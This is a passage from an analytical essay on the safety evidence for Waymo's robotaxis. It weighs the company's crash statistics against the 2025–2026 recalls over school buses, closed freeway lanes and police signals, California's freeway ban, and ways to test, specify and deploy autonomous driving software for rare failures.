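- **The roads are easier.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo's reply is that it compares them with human drivers in the same areas over the same period. That answers the objection for those cities but gives no support for a claim about other roads. In particular, Waymo describes its human benchmark as one for surface streets, so it says little about freeways.
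- **The company marks its own work.** Waymo chooses the benchmark and publishes the comparison. On the other hand, the crashes come from reports that it must file with the federal government, and the research has passed peer review. Waymo (2025) also publishes data files with the mileage in each city and the federal identifier of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.
- **The data are incomplete.** Some safety advocates make this point, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. One clear omission is dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. A car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody does not appear in the crash figures at all.

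On this evidence, Waymo's cars have very likely had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same city streets. Most of the failures that led to recalls in 2025 and 2026 were of a kind that this comparison does not measure.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Some Waymo cars drove past such buses, and the company issued a recall in December 2025. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for these cars the remedy is usually a software update. On 6 November 2026, federal regulators asked whether the fix had worked.

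The public record does not show which step of the company's testing missed the problem, so any diagnosis is an inference. A missing specification is the least likely explanation, because the rule is well known and the company's criteria include road rules. A flaw in the environment model is more likely. A search can only vary what the simulator contains, so if the simulated bus always stops in full view with its lights already flashing, the search would not test a car that is halfway past when the lights come on, or one that approaches behind a van.

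Replaying the known incidents as a regression test of the fix shows only that the new software handles those incidents. A fix for one arrangement of bus, road and traffic could leave another as dangerous as before, as with the patched crosswalk policy.

It would help to estimate how often the software breaks the rule per encounter with a stopped school bus, instead of per mile. Suppose the old software's rate was 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. A few weeks of violation-free driving after an update may include far fewer.

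### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*) because several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to pass a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which an officer holds back all traffic.

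Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls. One was for cars that entered a closed freeway lane and kept driving in it. The other was for cars that "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Reports differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, as does *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), which describes the federal filing. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. The higher figure is better supported. The lower one fits the "nearly 4,000" figure from June, so it is probably the earlier recall's total, repeated by mistake.

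Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or an injury in connection with them, but this is weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If 11 independent entries produce no collision, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision is still 24% per entry, and the people in a closed lane are often workers on foot.

Closed lanes most clearly need a regression test, because the problem returned within five months of a recall. The June reports concern closure signs on ramps, while the November recall concerns closed lanes in general. Perhaps the June remedy was too narrow, or its tests included too few layouts. Road crews close lanes with cones, barrels, signs or a parked truck, at different angles and often at night. Five kinds of marker, 6 layouts, 3 levels of light and 4 positions of the car already give 360 combinations, and replaying 11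 incidents covers at most 11 of them.

The specification may also have been incomplete. "Do not enter a closed lane" does not specify what a car should do once it is in one, and the November recall covers cars that kept driving in one. A second requirement could be to leave the lane, or stop, as soon as that is safe. A runtime monitor that checks only the distance to other objects would not help, because it would score an empty closed lane as safer than an open lane with traffic.

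Hand signals raise a different problem of specification. An earlier formula for them required a car to stop within five seconds of an officer's signal. A car that stops after three seconds and then drives on satisfies that formula. To rule this out, the formula needs an "until":

□ (officer signals stop → ◇₍₀,₅₎ (speed = 0 U officer waves the car on))

Nothing published shows that Waymo made this mistake. Its cars may have had the right requirement and misread the gesture, which would be a perception failure. For the traffic break, the most likely gap is in the environment model. A patrol car that weaves slowly across every lane is rare in recorded traffic, so a traffic model trained on recordings would seldom produce one.

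Hale reports that the filing contains no final fix for the closed-lane problem and that the cars are staying off freeways for now. Removing freeways from the ODD is an effective short-term remedy because it does not require finding the cause. The Machine Record cites a report that an update for the police-signal problem had already gone out.

An assessor applying the new UN rules might have caught these failures. The rules require reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions in the area where the cars will operate. School buses, roadworks and police officers are all foreseeable in California, so the assessor could have asked for tests of each. But the company could probably have shown some, and the assessor would then have had to notice which layouts were missing.

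### Why few crashes can go with many violations

The two latest updates imply that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At the average rate so far, they would have had about 34 injury crashes over that distance. If they also broke one particular rule once per million miles, and one violation in 100 caused an injury, they would have broken the rule about 50 times in those three months, or nearly four times a week. That would add only half an injury crash to the 34, which is too small an increase for any crash statistic to detect.

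Counting mistakes per mile also hides how badly a car handles a rare situation. If a car meets a lane closure once every 10,000 miles and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes only one such mistake per million miles. A human driver who gets 0.1% of closures wrong is ten times better at this task, even if that driver has five times as many injury crashes overall. A release review therefore needs a separate error limit for each important rule, measured per encounter.

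Driverless cars are also more likely than people to repeat a mistake. When one person misreads a set of cones, the next driver will usually read them correctly, but every car with the same software may misread them in the same way until someone changes the software or the cones. Shared software also makes the problem easier to fix, because one good update corrects the whole fleet.

Near-miss statistics can fill part of the gap. European Commission researchers tested two simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes of human drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure would help find tailgating or late braking, but it would probably miss a car alone in a closed lane, since there is no vehicle ahead of it. Finding those cases requires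 checking recorded drives and reports from police, road crews and schools directly against the rule.

### Staged deployment as continued testing

No company can find every rare failure before release, so the first months of service are also a test. Waymo has long expanded in steps. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays a step if a review shows that the cars are not ready. California adds its own steps. The state's motor vehicle department approved a larger operational design domain (ODD) for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo then used *Advice Letter 0004* to ask a second agency to approve the matching passenger safety plan.

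A small first stage limits the harm from a bad release but also how much the company can learn. Human drivers in the comparison had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new release needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse. The whole fleet covers that distance in about a day and a half, but if only 5% of the cars have the new software, it takes about a month. Over that distance, the chance of seeing a violation that happens once per million miles is only about 55%. A company that moves to the next stage after a month without an injury crash therefore has good evidence about common failures but little about rare ones.

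The main ethical objection to deployment is that the people at risk have not agreed to take part. A passenger chooses the car, but a child getting off a school bus or a worker in a closed lane does not. The usual answer is that human drivers put the same people at risk, and that delaying deployment would also harm people. If the reported difference of 841 injury crashes is even roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until they made no mistakes would have left many people injured.

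That answer is a strong defence of deployment in general, but a weaker defence of each part of it. The cars could have provided most of that benefit on city streets while staying off freeways with roadworks, so the average does not justify the freeway risk. Exposing the public to a failure is also harder to justify if the company could have found it another way. Cones, a parked bus and an actor in a police uniform are easy to set up on a test track, where everyone has agreed to take part. Road exposure is easier to justify for failures that depend on combinations nobody thought to stage.

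Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs to judge a system both by its total harm and by its conduct in single events. This is difficult when the two judgments conflict, as they did in November 2026, when California banned Waymo's cars from freeways even though the company could cite 82% fewer injury crashes. The ban was reasonable on the evidence, because the crash benchmark is for surface streets, the cars had repeatedly entered places where people work on foot, and the company had no final fix. It also let Waymo keep operating in cities, where the evidence is strongest.

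Known failures call for a stricter standard than unknown ones. Before the first car entered a closed lane, the company could say that it had looked for such problems and found none it considered unacceptable. After the June recall, it knew about the problem, and each further entry was a foreseeable result of continuing to drive near closures. A stopping rule fixed in advance would make the decision whether to continue less dependent on commercial pressure. For example, the company could commit to stop driving on a type of road after two violations of the same safety rule, and to return only after its cars had handled the situation successfully a set number of times on a track and in simulation. Publishing the rule would let regulators check whether the company had followed it.
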